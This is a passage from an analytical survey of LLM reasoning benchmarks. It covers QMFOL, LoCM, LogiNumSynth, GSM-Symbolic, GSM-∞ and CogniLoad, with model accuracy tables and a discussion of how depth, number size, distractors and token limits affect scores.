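In ScaleLogic, a richer logic changes both the kind of inference and the shape of the derivation, because a rule with two conditions requires establishing both. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that keeps depth and width separate. It uses monadic first-order logic, in which every statement describes a property of one thing ("x is enrolled"), so there are no relationships such as "visits".

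The generator starts with a chain of *D* rules, each leading to the next. It then makes *W* additions. For each one, it picks a rule at random and adds either a new condition, joined by "and", or a new alternative conclusion, joined by "or". The width is the number of these additions. With a depth of 3 and a width of 2, the result might be:

> Every enrolled student has a library card. Every student who has a library card and has paid the deposit can borrow a laptop. Every student who can borrow a laptop works at home or works in the library.

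This example adds the deposit and the library. Together, the three rules imply that every enrolled student who has paid the deposit works at home or in the library. The generator uses this combined rule to write questions whose answer is True, False or Unknown. Suppose that Ana is enrolled and does not work in the library. Then "If Ana has paid the deposit, she works at home" is True, and "Ana has paid the deposit and does not work at home" is False. If the only facts are instead that Ana is enrolled and has paid the deposit, "Ana works at home" is Unknown, because she might work in the library.

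Every property in the chain is new, so a solver can't skip any of the rules, and depth equals the number of rules needed, whatever the width. But the added conditions and alternatives never need their own derivation, because a stated fact or the question itself settles them. Width in QMFOL therefore measures how much a solver has to look up and keep track of, and it doesn't test fans like the one at the start of this section.

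The benchmark built with this generator crosses four depths and four widths (5, 10, 15 and 20 for each) with three answers, five numbers of distractors and four subjects. This is a full factorial design with 960 combinations, and three problems for each give 2,880. Zheng and colleagues ran eight models on all of them in the first half of 2026. The table shows the share of correct answers, overall and by the true answer:

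| Model | All | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4% | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 98.1% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9% | 99.1% | 90.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 80.0% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2% | 83.5% | 68.5% | 76.6% |
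| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 70.9% | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3% | 77.1% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort were about as accurate at depth 20 and width 20 as on smaller problems, so the benchmark was too easy to find their limits. The other models became less accurate as depth and width increased. Between the smallest combination (depth 5, width 5) and the largest, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost 13. Because both settings changed, these drops don't show whether depth or width had the larger effect.

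Models with similar scores used very different numbers of tokens (word fragments). Qwen3.5-27B averaged 14,990 per problem and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 12,468, while GPT-5.4 at high effort averaged 2,732. Token use also rose steeply with problem size for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini but stayed fairly level for GPT-5.4. A model can therefore stay equally accurate on larger problems by writing more, so token counts can show increases in difficulty that don't appear in accuracy scores.

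For the stronger models, the answer label made a bigger difference than going from the smallest problems to the largest. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of True problems right but only 11.9% of False ones, and it answered "Unknown" to 87.7% of the False ones. Depth can't explain the gap, because the generator can attach a True or a False conclusion to the same facts and rules, and both need every rule in the chain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models reason forwards from the premises. This leads directly to a True conclusion, but a False one requires the model to notice that what it has derived contradicts the conclusion it was asked about. A model that stops too early tends to answer "Unknown".

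The form of the question may also contribute. Many False questions state that an animal with certain properties exists, which is the negation of a statement about every animal. In one example, GPT-5.4 at high effort answered "Unknown" because the premises did not explicitly rule out such an animal, although the rules together implied that none could exist.

These results also show that depths from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.2% on problems up to depth 20, while the accuracy of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B fell markedly beyond depth 12 in ScaleLogic. A ScaleLogic problem has four candidates to check instead of one, and its extra conditions may need derivations of their own.

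### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Researchers disagree about whether models get steadily worse as problems get harder or cope up to some point and then fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Logical Phase Transitions* that accuracy is stable within certain ranges of complexity and collapses between them, which they compare to water freezing.

Their measure of complexity, called LoCM, combines the length of the reasoning with the number of logical operators in the problem:

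LoCM = √(weighted count of operators + 2 × number of reasoning steps)

Each "and" or "or" counts 1, each "not", "every" or "some" counts 2, each "if-then" counts 3, and each "either, but not both" counts 3.5. In the problem about Ana, the three rules contain three "every"s (6), three "if-then"s (9), one "and" (1) and one "or" (1). The "not" in the fact that she does not work in the library adds 2, and the three steps add 6. Leaving aside the operators in the question, the total is 25, so the LoCM is 5.

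Zhang and colleagues tested sixteen models on problems with three possible answers and sorted the problems into nine bins of increasing LoCM. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small. Four of them, with the average of all sixteen, scored as follows:

| Accuracy (%) by bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 54 | 37 | 39 | 37 | 33 |
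| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| Average of 16 models | 92 | 81 | 72 | 65 | 57 | 48 | 43 | 39 | 38 |

Qwen3-14B came closest to a collapse, losing 25 points between bins 6 and 7, the largest single drop among the sixteen models. For the typical model, the largest drop was about 19 points, and the fall from above 90% to near chance took several bins. Qwen2.5-7B had no plateau before it reached chance. The average declines by 4 to 10 points per bin until it levels off, but averaging would smooth out collapses that happened in different bins for different models, so the individual rows are better evidence. They show a fairly steady decline with some uneven steps, though some of the unevenness is probably noise. For example, Qwen3-4B scored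 35% in bin 4, 53% in bin 6 and 23% in bin 8.

Not every model fell to chance. DeepSeek V3.1 was still 47% accurate in the hardest bin, where random answers would be right a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues also compared problems with similar numbers of premises, to check that LoCM was not just a measure of length. Among the longer problems, accuracy again declined gradually as LoCM rose, from 78% to 67%, 62% and 50%.

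LoCM can't settle whether depth or logic matters more, because its parts rise together. A simplified version without the square root had a correlation of −0.391 with accuracy, compared with −0.370 for the number of steps alone and −0.385 for the operators alone, so either part predicts accuracy almost as well as the whole. LoCM also counts operators in rules that the answer doesn't need. An irrelevant rule of the form "every A is B" adds 5 to the sum under the square root, while a reasoning step adds only 2. ScaleLogic gives better evidence because it varies depth and logic independently, although it measures how much training models need, not how accurate they are once trained.

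Some sudden failures seem to be real. In the Prolog tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 was accurate through depth 12 and near chance by depth 22. Suppose a model takes one step per level of depth, has the same chance of error at each step, and guesses the answer after any error. If it scored 97% on true-or-false questions at depth 12, it would still score about 95% at depth 22. Slowly accumulating errors therefore can't explain a drop to chance, unless the number of steps grows faster than the depth or each step becomes harder as the problem grows.

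The first possibility alone can produce a collapse, even if the model has no threshold. If a model got 99.9% of steps right on graphs in which every rule has two conditions and each condition needs its own rule, it would complete the whole derivation correctly 94% of the time at depth 6, 77% at depth 8, 36% at depth 10 and 2% at depth 12. The same results form a smooth curve when plotted against the number of steps.

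## Numeric difficulty and its link to depth

LogiNumSynth's rules include calculations, unlike the problems in ScaleLogic, QMFOL and the Prolog tests. A user can make the calculations harder by adjusting the expression weights and the operand range, without changing the logic settings.

Liu and colleagues crossed an easy and a hard combination of these settings with easy and hard logic, which produced four datasets. EL-HN, for example, has easy logic and hard numbers. They added a fifth, exHL-HN, with "extremely hard" logic.

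| | EL-EN | EL-HN | HL-EN | HL-HN | exHL-HN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1–3 | 1–3 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 7–10 |
| Conditions per rule | 1 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–6 |
| Weights: constant, retrieval, calculation, aggregation | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Operand range | 1 to 10 | −100 to 100 | 1 to 10 | −100 to 100 | −100 to 100 |
| Entities, attributes, relationships | 10, 15, 10 | 10, 15, 10 | 10, 15, 10 | 10, 15, 10 | 30, 40, 40 |
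| Facts | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 × depth |
| Rules | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 × depth |
| Problems | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 |

Moving from easy to hard numbers makes the operands larger, makes some of them negative, and adds arithmetic to each rule. With easy numbers, one numeric rule in three contains a multiplication. With hard numbers, half the numeric rules are calculations with one multiplication each, and the other half are aggregations of two parts, each of which has a one-in-three chance of being a calculation. The average is therefore 5/6 of a multiplication per numeric rule, 2.5 times the average with easy numbers.

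The operand range also affects the logic, because numeric conditions must match exactly. If the program draws the numbers in conditions from the same range as the operands, a random condition is about 20 times more likely to match a given value in the easy datasets than in the hard ones. Distractor rules therefore apply by accident more often in the easy datasets, which works against the intended difference in difficulty.

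### Answer accuracy of models from 2024 and 2025

Liu and colleagues tested 29 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the answer accuracy of six of them when the prompt contained no solved examples:

| Model | EL-EN | EL-HN | HL-EN | HL-HN | exHL-HN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini (August 2025) | 99.6% | 92.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 54.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 99.0% | 92.6% | 98.2% | 92.6% | 38.5% |
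| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 98.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 68.0% | not tested |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (2025) | 97.6% | 89.6% | 83.4% | 65.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 92.0% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 38.8% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 50.2% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 5.0% | not tested |

Hard logic lowered GPT-4o's scores much more than hard numbers did, while hard numbers had the larger effect on the small Llama model. The two strongest models, GPT5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did almost as well with hard logic as with easy logic on the first four datasets. Liu and colleagues made exHL-HN to find out where these two would fail, and both did much worse on it. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

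Some of the other results probably reflect the test more than the models' abilities. Qwen2.5-32B scored 22.0% on EL-HN, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 68.4%. Phi-4-reasoning scored 22.6% on EL-EN, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same size, scored 97.6%. Truncated or badly formatted answers could produce these gaps, but Liu and colleagues do not explain them.

### Do hard numbers cost more when the logic is hard?

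The four main datasets form a two-by-two factorial design, which should show whether the two kinds of difficulty add up or make each other worse. For GPT-4o, the answer depends on how one measures the cost:

| GPT-4o | Easy numbers | Hard numbers | Cost in points | Cost in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy logic | 92.0% | 79.0% | 13.0 | 1.12 |
| Hard logic | 59.4% | 38.8% | 20.6 | 0.84 |

Hard numbers lower accuracy by 7.6 percentage points more under hard logic than under easy logic, but they lower the log-odds by less, so whether the two difficulties seem to reinforce each other depends on the scale. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Under easy logic, hard numbers lower accuracy from 92.0% to 79.0%, which reduces the odds from 11.5 to 3.8, a factor of about 3.1. Under hard logic, the odds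 fall from 1.46 to 0.63, a factor of only 2.3.

The reversal happens because a fixed change in log-odds moves accuracy most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%. Under easy logic, GPT-4o began at 92.0%, and hard numbers lowered its log-odds by 1.12 but its accuracy by only 13 points. Under hard logic it began at 59.4%, where a smaller drop in log-odds lowers accuracy by more points. The same 1.12 drop in log-odds would have lowered accuracy by 27 points, to 32.4%, while the same 13-point drop would have lowered it to 46.4%. The actual score, 38.8%, lies between the two.

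Sampling error also matters. With 500 problems in each dataset, the extra drop of 7.6 points has a standard error of about 3.8, and the difference of 0.28 in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.24. The interaction is therefore borderline when measured in points and indistinguishable from zero when measured in log-odds.

Suppose hard numbers add the same risk of error to every rule the solver applies. Under easy logic, they reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.0% to 79.0%, leaving it with 86% of its correct answers. Problems with hard logic have an average specified depth of 5 instead of 2, which probably means 2.5 times as many rules. GPT-4o should then keep 0.86^2.5, or about 68%, of its correct answers under hard logic, which predicts an accuracy of 40.6%. The same calculation predicts 70.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which scored 68.0%, and 67.3% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which scored 65.4%. All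 three predictions are within about 1.5 standard errors of the measured scores. For these models, longer derivations with more chances for error can explain the results without any special interaction between logic and arithmetic. The calculation is rough, because some rules conclude a relationship and involve no arithmetic.

The prediction fails for the two strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT5-mini. It gives 83.1% and 81.5% on HL-HN, but they scored 92.6% and 94.4%. Hard numbers lowered their scores by 6 to 8 points under easy logic and by 5 to 6 under hard logic. Arithmetic slips should become more common in longer problems, so something else probably caused many of these errors.

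The wording may be partly responsible. Only the hard datasets contain aggregations, and one of the subtraction templates uses the phrase "the difference between" two expressions without saying which to subtract from which. A solver who assumes the difference is positive will sometimes get the sign wrong. Longer problems should contain more of these ambiguous sentences, but they also give a solver more chances to notice the mistake. For example, if a later rule applies only when a value is exactly −438, a solver who has calculated 438 has a clue that the sign is wrong.

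### Chained multiplication makes the numbers grow

The number of multiplications in a problem depends on both the numeric settings and the depth. If every rule concluded a number, going from an average of 2 rules to 5 would raise the average number of multiplications from 0.7 to 1.7 with easy numbers and from 1.7 to 4.2 with hard ones. Hard numbers therefore add more arithmetic to a deep problem than to a shallow one.

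The multiplications also get harder, because the result of one becomes an input to the next. One of Liu and colleagues' published problems takes six steps, and three of them form this chain:

| Attribute | Calculation | Digits in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Marlyn's "acquired" | −65 × 86 + 39 = −5,551 | 4 |
| Jeramie's "soaring" | (−33 × −5,551 − 12) − (−28) = 183,199 | 6 |
| Suki's "alternative" | −84 × 183,199 − 48 = −15,388,764 | 8 |

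The facts and rules along this chain contain numbers of at most two digits, but the answer has eight digits. With easy numbers, three chained calculations can produce at most 11,110, and a third of the numeric rules set a constant, which stops the growth.

Written multiplication shows how the work adds up. Multiplying 86 by 65 takes four products of single digits, 5,551 by 33 takes eight, and 183,199 by 84 takes twelve. That makes 24 in total, twice as many as three separate multiplications of two-digit numbers would take. In general, if each multiplication adds two digits, a chain of *d* multiplications takes

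4 + 8 + … + 4*d* = 2*d*(*d* + 1)

digit products. Ten chained multiplications would take 220, while ten separate ones would take 40. The length of the chain rises in proportion to depth, but the arithmetic rises with its square. Not every deep problem contains such a chain, since a maximum or minimum can replace a huge value with a small one. In another published problem, the minimum of a seven-digit number and −69 hid a model's earlier mistake, so its answer was still correct.

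In the problem about Suki, the model that Liu and colleagues tested got the first five steps right and then answered −15,388,668. The correct product is −15,388,716, and the model's answer equals that product plus 48, when it should have subtracted 48. The model therefore probably got the eight-digit multiplication right and slipped on the easiest part of the step. The problem's English wording may have contributed to the error. Liu and colleagues print the formulas for this problem but not its wording. However, one example in their instructions for rewording rules has a similar mismatch, with a formula that adds 8 and a template sentence that describes "a subtraction of 8".

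The other three steps in this problem also involve arithmetic, but their results never enter another calculation. For example, Suki's "acquired" is −8,253, and the solver seems to need it only to establish that the next rule applies. An error there should break the logic because the rule's condition would no longer match, whereas an error in the chain of calculations carries through to the answer. Hard numbers can therefore cause both kinds of failure, and it is impossible to tell which occurred from a wrong final answer alone.

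Multiplication is probably the hardest operation in these rules. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that almost all models found minimums and maximums perfectly in tests of basic number skills. Models without long reasoning were also excellent at addition, but none scored above 60% on multiplication, measured by how close the answer came. Models that reason at length did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Long reasoning may be why GPT5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled hard numbers so much better than GPT-4o.

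This link also complicates the results on exHL-HN, which uses the same numeric settings as HL-HN. GPT5-mini's fall from 94.4% to 54.75% may not be due to harder logic alone, because longer derivations can produce much larger values. A chain of ten calculations could produce a 22-digit number. The number of conditions and the size of the world also rise with depth. Liu and colleagues did not make a version with extremely hard logic and easy numbers, which would have shown how much of the fall comes from arithmetic.

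### Number size as a hidden variable

Other benchmarks have had the same problem, sometimes without their makers noticing. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign of weak logical reasoning. They thought arithmetic was unlikely to explain the large drop on their most difficult version, because the numbers stayed below five digits and even a small model such as Gemma 2 9B calculates accurately in that range.

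Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of these models and found that the new versions contain systematically larger numbers than the originals. They measured this with each question's total "digit load", the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in it, so a question containing 12, 50 and 300 has a digit load of 1.1 + 1.7 + 2.5 = 5.3. They estimated effects in log-odds, with a separate baseline difficulty for each of the 100 questions, because 50 versions of one question are not independent tests. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change on the new versions, and accounting for digit load removed the effect in half of those.

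Digit load would be a poor measure of numeric difficulty for LogiNumSynth because it covers only the numbers in the text. The operands that lead to −15,388,764 all have one or two digits, so digit load would not reflect how the values grow along the chain.

Larger numbers can also cause logical errors. Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote GSM8K questions with numbers from six increasingly wide ranges and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic ones. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, made logical errors on 18% of the original questions and 38.5% of those with the widest range. The rate rose from 4% to 5.3% for GPT-4o and fell from 5% to 4% for o3-mini, an early reasoning model. This is evidence that numeric difficulty interacts with reasoning difficulty in weak models, but the interaction disappears in stronger ones.

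Models can lose accuracy on long chains of arithmetic even when the task requires no logical reasoning. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models two numbers and a complete list of operations to carry out on them, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". The models had no rules to choose and no distractors to ignore. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95, and Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, two of the largest models, each lost more than 55 percentage points. In many failures, the model gave no answer or stopped before finishing the procedure. Among the models that showed their steps, the share of steps completed correctly before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

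Lengthening a procedure in this test also changes the size of the numbers. In the simplest procedures, each step combines the latest result with the second input. If the only operation is multiplication and that input is at least 10, a procedure of 95 steps ends in a number with more than 90 digits. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result shrinks instead. Panda and colleagues round answers to three decimal places, so with a second input of 0.5 the correct answer becomes 0.000 after about a dozen steps, and further steps add no difficulty. The same increase in length can therefore make a problem nearly impossible or trivial, depending on the input range.

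Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step's inputs could come from. Allowing steps to use any of the last seven results, instead of only the previous one, reduced average accuracy by 23.85 points. They tested this only on procedures that mix all four operations, so the effect may differ when the numbers only grow.

### GSM-∞: more operations without larger numbers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, avoid growing values in a benchmark whose main setting is the number of arithmetic operations needed for the answer. Their generator builds a graph of quantities and keeps every value on the way to the answer positive and below four figures. A problem can then require 100 operations without ever involving a large number. Here is a short one, in simplified wording:

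> Bundle Ranch has 3 adult eagles. It has twice as many adult owls as adult eagles. Hamilton Farm has 4 times as many adult owls as Bundle Ranch.
>
> *How many adult animals does Bundle Ranch have?*

The answer is 3 + 6 = 9. The text never states the addition, so a solver has to know that the total is the sum of the kinds of animal mentioned, whereas LogiNumSynth's rules state every operation. Zhou and colleagues also generate reverse problems, in which the solver is given a total and has to subtract or divide to find one of its parts. Of the 18 models they compared on problems with two-part quantities such as "owls in Bundle Ranch", 17 did worse on the reverse version. On harder problems that also involve rates, such as newborns per adult owl, 13 did worse on the reverse version.

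The next table shows the number of operations at which accuracy on these harder problems first fell below 50% and below 10%. The last column is calculated for comparison, assuming every operation carries the same risk of error. Under that assumption, accuracy would fall to 10% after 3.3 times as many operations as it takes to fall to 50%.

| Model | Below 50% | Below 10% | Below 10%, if the risk per operation were constant |
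|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | more than 130 | 332 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 233 |
| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 166 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 17 | 20 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their thresholds do not apply to current ones. The smallest model behaved almost as if the risk were constant. The stronger ones stayed accurate for longer, then failed much faster than they would under a constant risk. The numbers stayed small, so growing values can't be the cause, but both the text and the models' answers get longer as the number of operations rises.

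Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy can drop suddenly because models reach their maximum output length, often 4,000 tokens. This happened to some models on the easiest problems, which consist of bare assignments such as "v1235 equals v1468 plus 1". The researchers made these problems harder by asking for every variable with a given value, so that models would fail before reaching the limit. They did not change the other two types of problem, so the limit may explain part of the steep decline there.

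They describe the decline as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100%, falls steeply and flattens out near zero:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *n* is the number of operations, *m* is the number at which accuracy reaches 50%, and *s* is the steepness. The curve fitted three quite different models closely on the two-part problems (R² above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). A sigmoid is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so each extra operation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount. For GPT-4o, the thresholds in the table imply a drop of about 0.18 per operation.

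The shape of the accuracy curve affects how to read the two-by-two comparison above. If accuracy follows a sigmoid, log-odds are the natural scale, and GPT-4o's results on LogiNumSynth show no clear interaction. If each step carries a constant risk of error, accuracy ratios are the natural scale, and the apparent interaction comes from the extra steps. Four datasets can't show which curve a model follows, because that takes results at many depths with the size of the numbers held fixed.

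GSM-∞ can also add noise, meaning quantities that the answer does not need. The generator calculates most of them from quantities that the answer does need, like Hamilton Farm's owls in the example, so they look relevant. Zhou and colleagues score models by the area under the curve of accuracy against number of operations. A model that solved everything up to 50 operations and nothing beyond would score about 5,000. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3,606 without noise, 935 when noise brought the text to 8,000 tokens, and 314 at 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 without noise (2,842) but higher at 8,000 tokens (1,182) and 32,000 tokens (813).

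The limit on the size of values does not apply to the added noise. Zhou and colleagues noticed that irregular values in the noise sometimes confused the models, so the noise setting changes the numbers a model reads as well as the length of the text.

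## Irrelevant facts, longer inputs and contradictions

Adding irrelevant material to a problem, such as the noise in GSM-∞, makes the text longer and reduces the share of it that matters to the answer. It often also makes the world larger, because the new statements bring in new people or properties.

A researcher can't change a problem's length while keeping both the number and the share of relevant statements fixed, because the number is the length multiplied by the share. Suppose a problem has 20 statements and the answer needs 10 of them. Adding 20 distractors doubles the length but lowers the relevant share from 50% to 25%. Keeping the share at 50% means adding 10 relevant statements and 10 distractors, so the answer requires more reasoning. The size of the problem's world can also vary at a fixed length, since 40 statements can describe 4 people in detail or 40 people in one statement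 each.

### Following one person through a list of updates

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, set out to control these loads separately. Their puzzles differ from the others so far because facts change. Each puzzle gives the starting state of several people, then a numbered list of updates that the solver must apply in order. This version adapts one of their examples:

> Brent wears green socks and purple gloves, and last listened to classical music.
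>
> Anthony wears purple socks and yellow gloves, and last listened to disco.
>
> Carl wears red socks and purple gloves, and last listened to classical music.
>
> 1. Everyone in green socks listens to electronic music.
>
> 2. Everyone with purple gloves whose last music was classical changes to yellow gloves.
>
> *Which gloves is Brent wearing?*

The answer is purple. Update 1 changes Brent's music to electronic, so update 2 applies only to Carl. A solver who checked update 2 against Brent's starting state would wrongly answer yellow.

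Three settings control each puzzle:

- *N* is the number of updates: 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- *ρ* is the percentage of updates that apply to the person in the question: 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 95.
- *d*, which Kaiser and colleagues call intrinsic difficulty, is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10. It sets the number of people (at least two), the number of attributes, the number of values each attribute can take (*d* + 1, or three when *d* is 1), and the largest number of conditions and changes in one update.

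To write an update, the program picks a person and copies some of that person's current values as the conditions. It then draws new values for some of the attributes. The update is relevant if the program picked the person in the question. Otherwise the update is a distractor, and the program discards it if it would also apply to the person in the question. Both kinds have the same form, so a solver can tell them apart only by comparing the conditions with the current state of the person in the question. The other people never affect the answer, so an efficient solver can ignore them and track one person's *d* attributes.

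### The effect of length

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models, most of them from 2025, on all 140 combinations of the settings. Thirteen open-weight models solved 100 puzzles per combination. The others, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, solved 10. The table shows accuracy by the number of updates, averaged over the other two settings:

| Model | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | Puzzles at 250 that hit the token limit |
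|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 32 of 350 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% | 24 of 348 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% | 268 of 350 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% | 16 of 350 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% | 1 of 3,500 |

Only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50% at 250 updates. Picking a value at random would be right 19% of the time on average, so DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B were not far above guessing.

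The last column matters because Kaiser and colleagues limited the prompt and the model's output together to about 32,000 tokens and counted any puzzle that hit the limit as wrong. This rule accounts for almost all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sharp drop. Gemini finished only 82 of its 350 longest puzzles, but it got 72 of those right (88%). GPT-5 got 84% of the puzzles it finished right. The finished puzzles were probably easier than the rest, so this doesn't show that Gemini was the better reasoner, but its 21% score is a poor measure of its ability to track updates.

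To compare the settings, Kaiser and colleagues fitted a regression for each model. For GPT-5 it is

log-odds of a correct answer = 17.34 − 0.39*d* − 5.11 log₁₀*N* − 7.04*ρ* + 5.62*ρ*²,

with *ρ* written as a fraction. Doubling the number of updates lowers the log-odds by about 1.5, as much as raising *d* by 4. Going from the shortest puzzles to the longest costs 5.6, while going from the lowest *d* to the highest costs 3.5. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that length is the dominant difficulty. That holds for the ranges they chose, and a wider range of *d* could have reversed it.

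The regression also predicts that accuracy will fall to 50% at 383 updates for GPT-5, 357 for o3, 105 for DeepSeek-R1 and 54 for Qwen3-32B. The two highest figures are extrapolations, since no puzzle had more than 250 updates.

The formula has no term for an interaction between *d* and *N*. In slides for ICLR 2026, Kaiser and colleagues report that each made the other's effect worse in 17 of the 22 models, but that GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interaction. They suggest that the strongest models handle the two loads almost separately. A simpler explanation is that there were fewer errors in which an interaction could appear. GPT-5 was tested on a tenth as many puzzles as the open-weight models and got only 105 of its 1,400 wrong.

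### The U-shaped effect of distractors

Most models were least accurate when 25% to 50% of the updates were relevant. GPT-5 scored 97% at the lowest share of relevant updates, 89% in the middle and 91% at the highest.

With a fixed number of updates, a higher share of relevant ones leaves fewer distractors to rule out but more changes to trace for the person in the question. A puzzle with 20 updates has one relevant update at 5% and 19 at 95%. A single relevant update changes the attribute in the question about half the time (for *d* of 3 or more), so the starting value is often the answer.

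At high *ρ*, a solver can usually answer correctly by finding the last update in the text that sets the attribute in the question and giving that value, without checking whom it applies to. The chance that this update is relevant is about *ρ*, so the method is right about 95% of the time when *ρ* is 95%, whatever the length and difficulty. Its average accuracy over the seven values of *ρ* is 50%, which is higher than that of 20 of the 22 models on the longest puzzles. Most models clearly did not follow this method consistently, but it shows why careless checking causes few errors when nearly every update is relevant.

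Some of the 140 combinations share the same number of relevant updates, which separates the effects better than *ρ* does. The next table uses the fitted regressions to predict accuracy at *d* = 5. The middle column adds 200 distractors to the first, and the last adds 200 relevant updates instead:

| Model | 25 relevant, 25 distractors | 25 relevant, 225 distractors | 225 relevant, 25 distractors |
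|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 92% | 79% |
| o3 | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 63% | 21% | 27% |

For GPT-5 and o3, adding 200 relevant updates lowered predicted scores more than adding 200 distractors. The weaker model had trouble with both. These predictions come from smooth curves fitted to results that include puzzles that hit the token limit. They still suggest that much of the benchmark's length effect comes from the amount of reasoning required.

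### What *d* = 10 means

GPT-5 had the highest score at *d* = 10, with 82%. It is hard to say what this score measures because *d* changes several things at once. A puzzle has two people with one attribute at *d* = 1 and ten people with ten attributes at *d* = 10. Over that range, the number of possible states for one person rises from 3 to about 26 billion, and the chance of guessing the answer falls from 33% to 9%. For weak models, the lower chance of guessing correctly accounts for most of the decline in scores. Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 33% to 11%, staying within about 3 points of chance throughout.

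The text also gets longer as *d* increases. An average update contains *d* + 1 clauses, so 250 updates contain 500 clauses at *d* = 1 and 2,750 at *d* = 10. If a clause takes about five tokens, the hardest prompts use about 14,000 of the 32,000 tokens before the model starts to reason. GPT-5 failed 50 of its 280 puzzles at *d* = 10, 29 of them because it ran out of tokens. It got 92% of the 251 puzzles it finished right. Its overall score of 82% therefore reflects medium reasoning effort and a tight token limit, and doesn't show what models released since August 2025 can do.

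### Irrelevant rules and irrelevant text

Distractors lengthen a prompt, so a model might fail because of the added length rather than the distractors' content. Zheng and colleagues tested this with QMFOL, their problem generator, which controls depth and width separately.

Their distractor rules share properties with the rules the answer needs. The program either copies a needed rule and replaces one property with a new one, or takes a property from the problem and links it to one to four new ones. If the problem says that every enrolled student has a library card, a distractor might say that every enrolled student has a locker. A solver working forwards from "Ana is enrolled" has to consider both. Each column of the table covers 576 problems:

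| Accuracy by number of distractor rules | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.4% |
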